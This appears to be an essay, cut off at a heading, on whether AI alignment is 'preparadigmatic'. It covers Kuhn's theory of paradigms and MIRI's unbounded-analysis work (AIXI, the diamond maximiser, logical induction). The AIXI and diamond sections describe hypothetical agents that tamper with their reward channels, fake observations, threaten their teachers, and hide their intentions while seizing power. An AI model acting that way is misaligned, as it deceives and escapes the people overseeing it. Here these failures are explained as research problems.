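# The claim that AI alignment is preparadigmatic: where it came from and how it has been used

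## What Kuhn meant by a field without a paradigm

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and also the research field that works on this problem. The problem exists because engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. They give a program examples to imitate or a score to raise, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until it does well. A system that does well in training may still have learned something the engineers did not intend, and the difference may show only later, in a situation nobody tested. Some alignment researchers run experiments on existing systems to find and remove such differences. Others use argument or mathematics to try to state what it would mean for a machine more capable than its overseers to do what they intend.

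Since about 2019, many alignment researchers have called their field "preparadigmatic", meaning that it has no shared theory, problems or standards yet. The word goes back to Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), who trained as a physicist and became a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn rejected the view that science steadily accumulates facts. He argued that a young field is divided among competing schools until some achievement unites it, and that long periods of settled work follow, occasionally interrupted by revolutions. Calling alignment preparadigmatic places it in the first of these stages, with its schools still competing.

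### Paradigms, exemplars and normal science

Kuhn first defines a paradigm in *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of the book. It is a scientific achievement new and impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival ways of working, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* and Lavoisier's chemistry are among his examples. Such an achievement combines a law, a theory, applications and instruments, and students enter the field by working through it. Because they learned from the same models, they seldom disagree later about fundamentals.

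Kuhn calls the research that follows normal science. Its problems are like jigsaw puzzles in that researchers can count on a solution existing, and rules settle what counts as one. For example, Newton's work implied that the attraction between two unit masses is the same for all matter everywhere. Newton could solve his own problems without estimating the size of this attraction, known as the gravitational constant, and for a century nobody else devised an apparatus that could measure it. Henry Cavendish made his famous measurement in the 1790s, and able experimenters went on refining the figure long afterwards. Without Newton's theory, they would have had no reason to expect a stable number. Kuhn concedes that normal science has a drastically narrow field of view and that the people who do it are often intolerant of new theories. He thinks these drawbacks are worth accepting, because researchers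 who take their foundations for granted can study a small part of nature in a depth they would otherwise never attempt.

Exemplars guide this work more directly than any other part of a paradigm. An exemplar is a concrete solved problem that a field accepts as a model for further work. Kuhn explains the idea through physics students, who often complain that they understood a chapter perfectly but cannot do the exercises. Students who know Newton's second law, f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration), still have to work out what form it takes in a given situation. For a falling body it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and s the distance fallen in time t. For a pendulum of length l at angle θ it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²). Students learn to find the right form by doing problems until they can see a new situation as like an old one.

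Working scientists also solve new problems by modelling them on solved ones. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope picks up just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he came to see a pendulum as a similar case. Christiaan Huygens then solved the problem of a solid, extended pendulum by imagining it as many of Galileo's point-sized pendulums tied together, and Daniel Bernoulli worked out the speed of water leaving a tank by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and gives researchers a standard for judging proposed solutions. A field with no common exemplar therefore lacks both a theory and a common way of telling good work from bad.

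### Electricity before Franklin

Kuhn's best-developed example of a field in its early period is the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century. In *The Route to Normal Science*, he writes that there were almost as many views about the nature of electricity as there were important experimenters. Yet they did real experiments, most of them read one another's work, and their theories all drew partly on the same mechanical philosophy of small particles in motion.

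The early electrical researchers Kuhn described differed over which effects were basic, and each group best explained the effects it had started from. One group started from attraction and the generation of electricity by rubbing. It tended to treat repulsion as a side effect of mechanical rebound, and it put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had only recently discovered. Another group took attraction and repulsion to be equally basic, but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, which explained conduction easily but left the group struggling to account for many attractions and repulsions.

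Only the fluid theorists had reason to think that electricity could be bottled. Several of them tried, and in the mid-1740s at least two investigators independently arrived at the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin set out to explain the jar almost from the start of his electrical research, and Kuhn judged his success to be the most effective argument for his theory. Some time between 1740 and 1780, electricians became able to take the foundations of their subject for granted. They added few new kinds of phenomena to their lists in those decades, but their work became more precise and specialised, and they increasingly reported it in articles for each other instead of books for the learned public.

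### Four features of the early period

Kuhn never drew up a checklist for recognising a field at this stage, but four features keep returning in his descriptions.

1. Rival schools. Before Newton, some writers on optics took light to be particles given off by bodies, some a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and some an interaction of the medium with something the eye sends out. Each school leaned on the observations that its own theory explained best and patched up or postponed the rest.

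2. Constant return to foundations. With no common body of belief to rely on, Kuhn writes, each author on optics felt forced to "build his field anew from its foundations". The resulting books addressed the other schools as much as they addressed nature.

3. No agreed set of problems. Where no theory sorts the facts, every fact looks equally relevant. Seventeenth-century compilers of "natural histories" of heat recorded heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, next to the warmth of dung heaps, which was far too complicated to be of use to anyone for a long time. Almost none of the early histories of electricity mentioned that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. Their authors thought the effect mechanical.

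4. No agreed standard for a good result. The period is full of debates over legitimate methods and over what counts as a solution, and in Kuhn's view these debates do more to mark off the schools than to bring them together.

A field without a paradigm is hard to assess from outside. Each school can see its own progress, but because every school questions the foundations of the others, evidence of progress by the field as a whole is, in Kuhn's words, "very hard to find". Such a field can still achieve a good deal. Kuhn insists that the early optical writers were scientists and that Newton built on what they had found.

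None of the four features is decisive alone. Debates over foundations and standards also break out in old and successful sciences just before and during a revolution, as they did when quantum mechanics displaced Newton's mechanics, so a field with such debates may be in crisis rather than at an early stage. Deep disagreement doesn't always mean that a field lacks a paradigm either. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century argued, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist, but they based their work on the same laws of chemical proportion. Kuhn later wrote that how much agreement a group needs depends on what the group does. Judging how far alignment research shows the four features requires evidence about that field.

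### How a first paradigm wins

A paradigm gains its standing, on Kuhn's account, by solving a few problems that "the group of practitioners has come to recognize as acute", and by solving them better than its competitors do. The order of events is important here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a breakthrough by one school on problems that the competing schools share. The success draws people over from the other schools. In accepting the solution they also take on the theory, the methods and the instruments that went into it, and so agreement on fundamentals comes after agreement on an achievement. The schools do not negotiate their way to a common framework first. (Alignment writers dispute whether their colleagues have read Kuhn correctly on this point.)

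This is in slight tension with the third feature on the list, the lack of an agreed set of problems. If the schools had no problems in common, no solution could impress them all. They may have worked on different sets of problems and ranked them differently, but they must have shared at least a few. The Leyden jar seems to have been a shared problem. It came out of one school's speculation, but once it existed, every electrician had a strange and powerful device to explain.

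A theory can become a paradigm without explaining everything, and Kuhn says no paradigm ever has. Franklin's theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed a version with two fluids instead of one, and electricians disagreed about it for years. But they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and they continued their work. Those who still rejected Franklin's theory mattered less and less. Franklin reported that the Abbé Nollet, once the most influential electrician on the Continent, lived to see himself the last of his sect, except for one pupil.

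Kuhn meant this as a pattern for the natural sciences. The Routledge guide to his book names physics, astronomy, chemistry, biology and geology, and sets the social sciences and the humanities apart. When Kuhn tied a field's first journals and societies to its first paradigm, he made an exception for medicine, technology and law because they exist mainly to meet a need from outside. According to Kuhn, a scientist in a mature field can pick problems that the available tools will probably solve, whereas an engineer or a doctor often has to work on urgent problems whether or not the tools exist. He remarks that the really pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles, since they may have no solution. People mostly take up alignment because they think it is pressing, so it may belong with medicine and engineering. In that case, the field could thrive without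 looking like the study of electricity after Franklin.

### What Kuhn later changed

Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic critic, found that Kuhn had used "paradigm" in at least twenty-two ways in the original book. In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, Kuhn admitted that the word had helped to make the book "too nearly all things to all people", and reduced the uses to two. The broad sense, which he renamed the "disciplinary matrix", covers everything the members of a scientific group share that makes their communication easy and their judgements similar. It includes formulas such as f = ma, favourite models (a gas as a swarm of tiny billiard balls) and values such as accuracy and consistency. The narrow sense, which he thought was the deeper of the two, covers only the model solutions, and he called these "exemplars".

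In a 1969 postscript to *Structure*, Kuhn also took back part of his picture of the early period. He now said that the schools of that period have paradigms too, since the members of each school share theories, examples and values, as later scientists do. When a field matures, it acquires a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and assures a clever enough researcher of success. By this later standard, it is literally false to say that a field with working schools has no paradigm. One can still make the narrower claim that no paradigm in the field yet supports this kind of puzzle-solving.

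Kuhn also corrected his account to say that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners rather than a subject matter. These groups can be small, typically perhaps a hundred people and sometimes fewer than twenty-five. Several groups may study the same subject, each with its own settled habits. Alignment includes both experimenters and mathematicians, so asking whether it has a paradigm may be premature until someone has worked out how many communities it contains.

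### Three things the claim can mean

Someone who says alignment is preparadigmatic may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

The most modest version of the claim is that alignment researchers belong to rival schools, keep reopening basic questions, and share neither a list of problems nor a standard for results. One can check this by looking at what they write and how they judge each other's work. It could be true even if one of the schools were already on the right track. The same description fit electricity research in 1745, when the fluid theorists already had the idea that the field would later adopt.

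Someone who calls alignment preparadigmatic may instead mean that the field's concepts are confused. On this view, words like "goal" or "agent" do not yet refer to anything definite enough to reason about, and more experiments will not help until they do. Kuhn lends this some support when he explains why electricians did better once they had a common theory, quoting Francis Bacon's remark that truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion. But disagreement alone does not establish confusion. The early electricians held real theories, drawn partly from experiment, and most of those theories were wrong. Agreement does not guarantee clarity either. Physicists had a settled notion of simultaneity for generations before Einstein made them revise it. Anyone who claims that the field's concepts are confused has to show where a particular concept fails.

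The third claim is a prediction, easily missed in the prefix "pre-", that a paradigm will come. Kuhn addresses this in his reply to critics in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), where he uses "proto-sciences" for fields that produce testable conclusions but make no clear-cut progress. His examples include chemistry before the mid-eighteenth century and many of the social sciences of his day. He is confident that some further fields will mature, but equally firm that no method can bring this about. Maturity, he says, "comes most surely to those who know how to wait". He complains that social scientists misread him if they hope to improve their field by first legislating agreement on fundamentals and then turning to puzzles.

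That is weak support for a forecast about any particular field. Kuhn's examples of early periods come mostly from sciences that did mature, which is how historians came to regard those periods as early. His reply in Lakatos and Musgrave also sets four conditions for a field to count as mature. Its theory and technique must yield concrete predictions about some range of phenomena. Those predictions must succeed consistently for some interesting part of that range. The technique must rest on a theory that justifies it, explains its limits and suggests how to improve it. And improving it must be hard enough to require real talent. Ptolemy's astronomers could always predict a planet's position within known limits of error. The astrologers working alongside them also made predictions, but apart from the tides and the average menstrual cycle they could not say in advance which ones would come true,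 and astrology never became a science.

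## The argument from unlimited computing power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on alignment, looked for failures in the field's concepts by imagining that computing power was unlimited. If researchers still could not write a program that does what they want, faster machines would not help them, and they must be missing an idea. Nate Soares made this argument in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), a post for the institute's summer fundraiser, when its research team had three members. The post describes alignment as a young field that lacks tools. It does not mention paradigms, but it contains the strongest early case that some of the field's basic concepts were not yet fit to reason with.

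Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, describes the same method in *unbounded analysis*. An unbounded solution is a procedure that would solve a problem on a computer of unlimited size, even if no one could ever run it. A bounded solution runs on a real machine. An unlimited computer could run that too, so anyone who cannot state an unbounded solution does not have a bounded one. Someone with an unbounded solution may still be decades away from anything useful.

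### From Poe to Deep Blue

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that seemed to play chess. Poe argued that a person must be hiding inside, because no machine could play. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board, and the opponent may do anything the rules allow. The Turk did contain a human player, but Poe was wrong that no machine could play chess. Yudkowsky finds the argument amazingly sophisticated for its time, since Poe had noticed the multiplying possibilities that make chess require so much computation.

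In 1950 Claude Shannon published a procedure for playing perfect chess. Score a finished game 1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. The value V of any position s then follows from the values of the positions that can come after it:

- V(s) = the score, if the game is over at s
- V(s) = the largest V(s′) among the positions s′ that White can move to, if it is White's turn
- V(s) = the smallest V(s′) among the positions s′ that Black can move to, if it is Black's turn

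This rule is known as minimax. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can steer the game to a White win or a Black win and will choose the Black win, so the move is worth −1. After the second, Black can choose between a draw and a White win and will choose the draw, so the move is worth 0 and White should play it. A program that followed every possible game to its end and applied this rule would never make a mistake. Games end in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the tree of possible games is finite, though far too large for any real computer to search. The program does not need to know which reply Black will choose, because it works through all of them, so the opponent's freedom is not the fatal obstacle Poe took it to be.

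Soares counts forty-six years from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion. Yudkowsky counts forty-seven, to the 1997 match. Programmers needed new ideas in between, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches of the game tree that cannot change the result, but they knew what they were approximating. Without that knowledge, Poe could not have started, even with a faster machine.

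Chess makes the argument look a little easier than it is, because the rules define winning exactly and any program can check a final position for checkmate. People who want a machine to do something in the world usually have no such test of whether it has succeeded.

### AIXI and its reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter introduced an unbounded solution to it in 2000, under the name AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simple version in one line:

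aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The agent and its environment take turns for m cycles, and k is the current cycle. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. The letter q stands for a computer program that might be running the environment, and ℓ(q) is the length of that program in bits. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the sequence of observations and rewards that q produces if the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₘ. "Arg max" picks the action that makes the rest of the expression largest.

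The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program that would produce a given history of observations and rewards. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so simple explanations count for much more than complicated ones. A 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. When a program's output disagrees with what the agent has seen, the program drops out of the sum, and AIXI needs no other kind of learning. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end. The alternating max and Σ search a tree much as minimax does in Shannon's program, except that AIXI averages over what the environment might do instead of taking the worst case.

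Even a very large computer could not run AIXI exactly. Hutter calls it "limit-computable", meaning a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right action, though in general nobody can tell when they have settled. Cut-down versions can run, and one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pac-Man without being told the rules.

As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, but no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. So even with unlimited computing power, this solution depends on choosing the weights well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a bad choice, the "dogmatic prior" due to Leike and Hutter, under which the agent is almost sure that any departure from some arbitrary routine will bring zero reward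 forever. Such an agent sticks to the routine and never finds out that it was wrong.

AIXI's more important defect for alignment is that it maximises the number that arrives on its reward channel, regardless of what the programmers meant by that number. Soares illustrates this with a box that displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. The agent can get high scores only by answering well if the box is indestructible, but if the agent can break it open, an exhaustive search through possible plans will very likely find that altering the box to give top marks forever scores higher than answering questions.

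Hutter was less sure. He thought a robot with AIXI for a brain would probably not hack its own reward system, because it would die and lose its later rewards, though he did expect it to manipulate or threaten its teacher. He also referred readers to a contrary argument by Ring and Orseau, which *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises. Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. The agent gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step with the box and a lower average without it, so a reward-seeking agent will use the box. Their argument is not a complete proof. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a capable agent could avoid dying by first securing its electricity and spare parts, hiding its intentions until it was safe to tamper. The risk of dying would then give the agent a reason to take power before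 tampering.

Yudkowsky calls AIXI a watershed in alignment theory, partly because it let people show exactly how a fully specified design would go wrong. But he notes that its formula treats the agent as separate from its world. If the agent can take a drug that changes its reasoning, or drop an anvil on its own head, no solution is known, even with unlimited computing power.

### A computer the size of Jupiter

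Soares then asks how anyone would program a computer to pursue a goal in the outside world. His imagined computer is the size of Jupiter, is programmed in Python, and has access to the internet and a number of robotic factories and laboratories. Its task is to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

The goal is deliberately simple and leaves human values out of the problem. *Diamond maximizer*, an article on Arbital, a website that published much early alignment theory, defines the goal more exactly. A carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons and any number of neutrons, and the score is the total time, measured as relativity requires, that all such atoms spend bound to exactly four others. If nobody can write a program that pursues even this goal, then the complexity of human values, which people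 often blame for the difficulty of alignment, cannot fully explain it.

Soares divides the work into three steps: modelling the world, predicting what would happen under each plan, and ranking the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain. AIXI's way of modelling the world doesn't help with the ranking, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs and the only parts with a known meaning are their outputs, the next observation and the next reward. An agent that seeks reward needs only those outputs, but one that makes diamond has to find the carbon atoms inside the hypothesis, which may store them in any format or not at all.

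Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers the obvious fixes. For example, if the programmers give the agent the goal of seeing diamonds, it can put pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a similar example of an agent feeding its reward function fake observations of diamonds. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a general class of goals. But these goals concern the history of the agent's interactions, so two worlds that look the same to the agent get the same score.

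Another repair restricts the agent's hypotheses to simulations of atoms in which carbon always carries the code 6. A short function can then count the 6s bound to four other 6s. The problem arises when the agent knows only the atomic physics of 1900 and meets nuclear and quantum effects, which none of its hypotheses directly describes. The simplest hypothesis that still fits is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to make diamond in the imaginary world outside that computer, and no one knows what it would do in ours. A person who learned that carbon atoms contain protons would still mean the same material by "diamond". Arbital calls the task of giving a machine this ability "utility rebinding" and reports no candidate formula for it.

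Programming today's physics into an agent would only postpone the problem until the next discovery. A realistic agent would face it much sooner, because it would keep several descriptions of the same things, such as one in terms of wings for aerodynamics and one in terms of atoms for chemistry. It would revise these whenever it found a more efficient description.

### Two programs that agree on everything

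A hypothetical example shows why more observation would not help. A sealed chamber holds 100 carbon atoms, all of them in graphite. The agent can *press*, which turns ten atoms of graphite into diamond, or *load*, which adds ten atoms of graphite. After each action it reads two instruments, one for the number of atoms in the chamber and one for the number in diamond.

Program A models the chamber with two counts, the atoms in diamond (d) and the atoms in graphite (g). Program B uses the total number of atoms (t) and g.

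| | A stores (d, g) | B stores (t, g) | Both predict (total, diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (0, 100) | (100, 100) | (100, 0) |
| After one press | (10, 90) | (100, 90) | (100, 10) |
| After one load | (0, 110) | (110, 110) | (110, 0) |

Suppose the designer has studied A, seen that the first number represents the amount of diamond, and told the agent to make that number as large as possible. An agent that uses A will press, but one that uses B will load and fill the chamber with graphite. No experiment can decide between the programs, because they make the same predictions for every possible sequence of actions, so the ratio of their weights in AIXI's formula never changes. This doesn't matter for a reward-seeker, because both programs predict the same reward.

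Anyone who reads the two programs can see that diamond is d in A and t − g in B. AIXI has no rule for finding it in every program, including programs nobody has read. The designer could define the goal by the diamond instrument's reading instead, but then tampering with the instrument would satisfy the goal just as well as making diamond. Observations alone therefore do not fix the goal. Some other constraint might, and people do somehow use the word "diamond" to refer to diamond itself.

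### Logical induction

The method did lead to an unbounded solution for a different question. In 2015 Soares listed the ideal handling of logical uncertainty among the problems MIRI was working on. The following year five MIRI researchers gave a partial answer in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which presents a condition for good reasoning about unproved statements and an algorithm that meets it.

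People are logically uncertain when they know exactly what a calculation is but have not had time to finish it. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that fact, along with every other truth of arithmetic. A perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having computed anything.

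Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 50% will buy or sell its share for 50 cents. Their condition is, roughly, that no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited tolerance for loss can make unlimited profits from these prices over time. Suppose the reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every n. A trader could sell one share a day, collect 30 cents each time and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, gaining an average of 20 cents a day indefinitely. The condition rules this out, so the price has to move towards 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better than chance. Many other good properties follow from the same condition, including that the reasoner's beliefs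 become consistent in the limit and that it learns to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones.

Before this result, researchers did not know what would count as a satisfactory account of logical uncertainty, so they listed desirable properties, some of which go back to I. J. Good in 1950. The result showed that a single condition implies many of these properties. For a small group, it could serve as an exemplar in Kuhn's sense. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature" and uses its market as a starting point for further theory.

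Unlike AIXI, the logical induction algorithm is computable, but it did not give engineers anything to build. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it has no way of choosing which questions to work on. It also does not solve the problem of identifying carbon in a world-model. The result is good evidence that asking for an unbounded solution can turn a vague question into a precise one with an answer. It does not settle whether such answers make AI systems safer, a question critics later pressed when they judged MIRI's work.

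### What the critics said in 2015

Soares particularly expected people to dispute the claim that problems found in this way would yield tools for building safer AI, whatever design its engineers ended up using. In the comments under *MIRI's Approach*, Jacob Cannell disputed this claim and nearly everything else.

Cannell suggested that a vast computer might make the problem harder. An agent with that much power will model the distant future, where the possibilities multiply exponentially, and it becomes almost impossible to define what is good across all of them. Children start with a limited model of the world and extend it together with their values, and a machine could do the same. Soares replied that anyone with too much computing power can simply leave some of it unused. This is logically correct, but Cannell was talking about the difficulty of finding the right algorithm. Programmers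 who want to simulate an infinite universe will look for the wrong kind of algorithm if they start by imagining infinite hardware. The practical method, which some video games use, needs an amount of computation that does not depend on the size of the world.

Another commenter applied this argument to the diamond example. AIXI can in principle replace every rough description with one true model of the world, so it is natural to ask what happens if that model has no carbon atoms. An agent with limited resources never has one true model and instead switches between rough and detailed ones. Its designers have to ensure that the right configurations in the detailed model correspond to "carbon" in the rough one. The commenter expected AI researchers to solve this by experiment in the ordinary course of their work, since any general AI would need a solution.

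That is a good objection to MIRI's choice of problem. Soares had said that MIRI picks problems that ordinary AI research is unlikely to address, and this one may not qualify. But the commenter's version requires a way to match concepts across models, which nobody had in 2015, so it was still missing an idea, though a different one.

Yudkowsky concedes the related danger that assuming unlimited computing power can make the hard part of a problem disappear. For example, a researcher studying how an agent could have good reason to trust a successor it builds could assume that the agent simulates the successor exactly. But the agent would then have to be larger than its successor, which excludes the case of an agent improving itself. Yudkowsky treats a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign. He also admits that researchers are more likely to miss their own mistakes because they cannot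 run unbounded programs.

Cannell also objected that the approach belonged to an older computer science, obsessed with exact solutions. Cannell compared machine learning to computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations and test which ones work. Soares answered that he would readily accept a statistical solution, and that even AIXI never identifies its environment exactly. He compared the situation to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from databases of facts with many ad hoc rules. Their builders could have concluded that nothing more principled was possible, but Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a whole class of these methods. Cannell disputed this history and replied that graphical models had taken over in a few areas such as medical diagnosis, but that robotics, vision and speech recognition kept using hand-made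 systems for decades, until neural networks began to replace them.

### Progress without the theory

Later developments have supported Cannell on that last point. Soares had imagined asking a programmer from the future how to make a system build a many-levelled model of the world. He expected the programmer to explain a method, and asked whether Cannell instead expected to hear that it was just a big neural net, trained for a long time. An engineer in 2026 would have to say something close to that. Hutter made a similar diagnosis of AI as a whole in his 2012 article, writing that the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence had held up progress. AI has since advanced enormously, although researchers have never settled on a definition.

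The argument holds up against this better than one might expect. Soares granted in 2015 that neural-network researchers could probably have got quite far without probability theory. He also counted image recognition and conversation among the problems people already knew how to solve with unlimited computing power, given an indestructible box to score the answers. He described deep learning as a way to solve such problems with the computing power actually available. Deep learning's later success with language fits that description.

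Soares's case for theory rested mainly on safety. He cited a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit instead used the tracks on the board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Testing the search on a simulated board that left out radio would not have revealed this failure. Cannell proposed to test safety early, on a population of childlike AIs, and to keep the safest designs as the population grew more intelligent. Soares endorsed the reply that such results are useful only if they still hold once the systems have more resources.

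However, the argument's first step is ambiguous. "Nobody can write the program" may mean that nobody has a program that would work, or that nobody has one they understand. Instructions for training a large neural network are themselves a short program, and an unlimited computer could run it for as long as anyone liked. A trained system that reliably made diamond would refute the argument under the first meaning but not under the second. Under the second, though, the argument needs a further premise, that people cannot safely rely on a powerful system without understanding it. The oscillator supports this premise somewhat, but the history of chess does not.

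### Language models and the diamond

*alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey their intentions to a computer, which they could not do ten years ago. As Nick Bostrom had pointed out in 2014, programming languages have no word for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it in mathematical operations. A language model learns the meaning of "happiness" from the way people use the word in its training text. Further training then gets the model to act on what people ask. In an early success, human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The post calls alignment tractable but not solved, since simple tricks still get models to misbehave and their good behaviour does not extend as far as one would like.

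The post is about human values, but its reasoning applies at least as well to diamond. A current language model can define diamond, describe its crystal structure, explain what protons consist of and discuss whether carbon-14 should count. It can easily switch between levels of description, and if told that quarks are made of smaller particles, it would still identify what jewellers sell as diamond. In 2015 Soares did not know how to set up any system that would reliably learn to do this.

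Such a model still does not complete the program for the Jupiter-sized computer. One could let AIXI do the planning and have a language model judge the predicted futures. But AIXI's hypotheses output only observations, so the language model would be judging webcam images. AIXI would search every possible plan for the images rated highest, and faked images would score very well. One could instead plan with the trained network's own model of the world, in which something presumably corresponds to diamond, but this brings back the problem of the two programs. Two networks could give the same answers for every diamond that people have described and different answers for a material that nobody has made, and a search for the highest score is likely to end up among such cases. This hardly matters to a company running a diamond factory under ordinary conditions, with people checking the product,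 but it matters a great deal for MIRI's problem, in which the goal is to make as much diamond as physics allows.

A system can also know what diamond is and pursue something else. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why helpful chatbots should not give people hope. Soares answered with an analogy to human evolution from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Yudkowsky. Natural selection favoured people who had children, and people went on to invent contraception. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the book's website, says that AIs may end up with some humanlike drives, but that a handful of them would not produce a good outcome for humans. An AI might, for example, preserve humanity in an edited form that it preferred.

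The 2026 post offers some evidence on this question. Models trained only to write insecure code also become unpleasant and misaligned on unrelated tasks, and the post argues that training in helpfulness spreads just as widely. If it does, part of the conceptual problem becomes an empirical one, because researchers can test how far the effect reaches. There has been no progress since Soares on the rest of the problem, which is how to specify a goal that stays fixed under unlimited search.

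### A missing concept and a missing paradigm

Even if the argument is right that alignment lacks a concept of this kind, the field could still have a paradigm, since Franklin's theory became one despite the gap in it. The lack of a paradigm also does not show that a concept is missing, as the rival schools of early electricity make clear.

MIRI's researchers had a method for finding problems and agreed conditions for choosing among them. Their model solutions were Shannon's procedure and AIXI, and later logical induction. They judged a result by whether it would let someone write the program if computing power were unlimited. These shared methods and standards did for a small group much of what Kuhn says a paradigm does for a larger one, even though the group insisted that central concepts were missing.

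The disagreement in the comments is better evidence that the field as a whole had no paradigm, though it is only one example. Soares wanted to understand why a system would be safe before anyone relied on it. Cannell thought that the most interesting solutions would often be too complex for formal analysis and that experiments were the best anyone could do. Either could have succeeded by his own standard without persuading the other. Kuhn described this kind of debate about standards, and this one would have continued even if MIRI had found every concept it was looking for.

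## From talk of confusion to talk of paradigms, 2011 to 2018

At least one writer applied Kuhn's vocabulary to artificial intelligence as a whole before alignment researchers took it up. In *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, Daniel Burfoot (2011) tried to explain why AI had achieved so little in over fifty years. His argument did not involve safety, and he concluded that AI was "quite simply, a field without a paradigm".

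### Why Burfoot thought AI had no paradigm

On Burfoot's reading of Kuhn, a paradigm determines which questions belong to a field, which of those are important, and how to judge an answer. AI researchers had no such guidance. Many had tried to define intelligence, but no definition was widely accepted. Burfoot thought that in a mature field, the later chapters of a textbook would build on the earlier ones. In Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, the early chapters covered topics such as searching through possible solutions and the later ones covered language and robotics, but a roboticist had no special need to know the early material. Researchers also tended to start from a favourite method and then pick questions it could handle.

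People kept proposing paradigms for AI. One was STRIPS, a way of writing planning problems that represents the world as a list of statements. If truck A is in Miami, driving it to Houston deletes the statement that it is in Miami and adds one that it is in Houston. So many practical problems fit this form that a program able to solve them all would be extremely useful. Researchers worked on STRIPS for decades and agreed on test problems, such as delivering parcels with the least time and fuel, but according to Burfoot they made little progress. Theorists had proved the basic problem NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. Burfoot suspected that newer programs scored better mainly because their designers had exploited quirks of the tests. If he was right, a field can agree on its problems and on how to score results and still have no working paradigm.

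Burfoot's own candidate was data compression. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, because a word assigned probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits. A word with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1000 takes about ten. Researchers would compete to compress the same large database, with the size of the program counting against them, and anyone could check who had won. Burfoot predicted that a small community compressing English text would end up with dramatically better results in translation and grammatical analysis than the specialists had.

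Burfoot has turned out to be largely right. Engineers train language models to predict text, and the same models now translate far better than the specialised systems of 2011. Burfoot expected researchers to get there by refining an explicit theory of how English works, but the networks learned the regularities themselves, in a form that people have trouble reading. This success then drew researchers from many parts of AI into a common way of working without first settling the definition of intelligence, which is roughly the order of events Kuhn described. AI may therefore have acquired the paradigm that Burfoot found missing. Alignment doesn't automatically inherit it, because a low prediction error doesn't show whether a system will do what its designers intend.

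### Flynn's tangled questions

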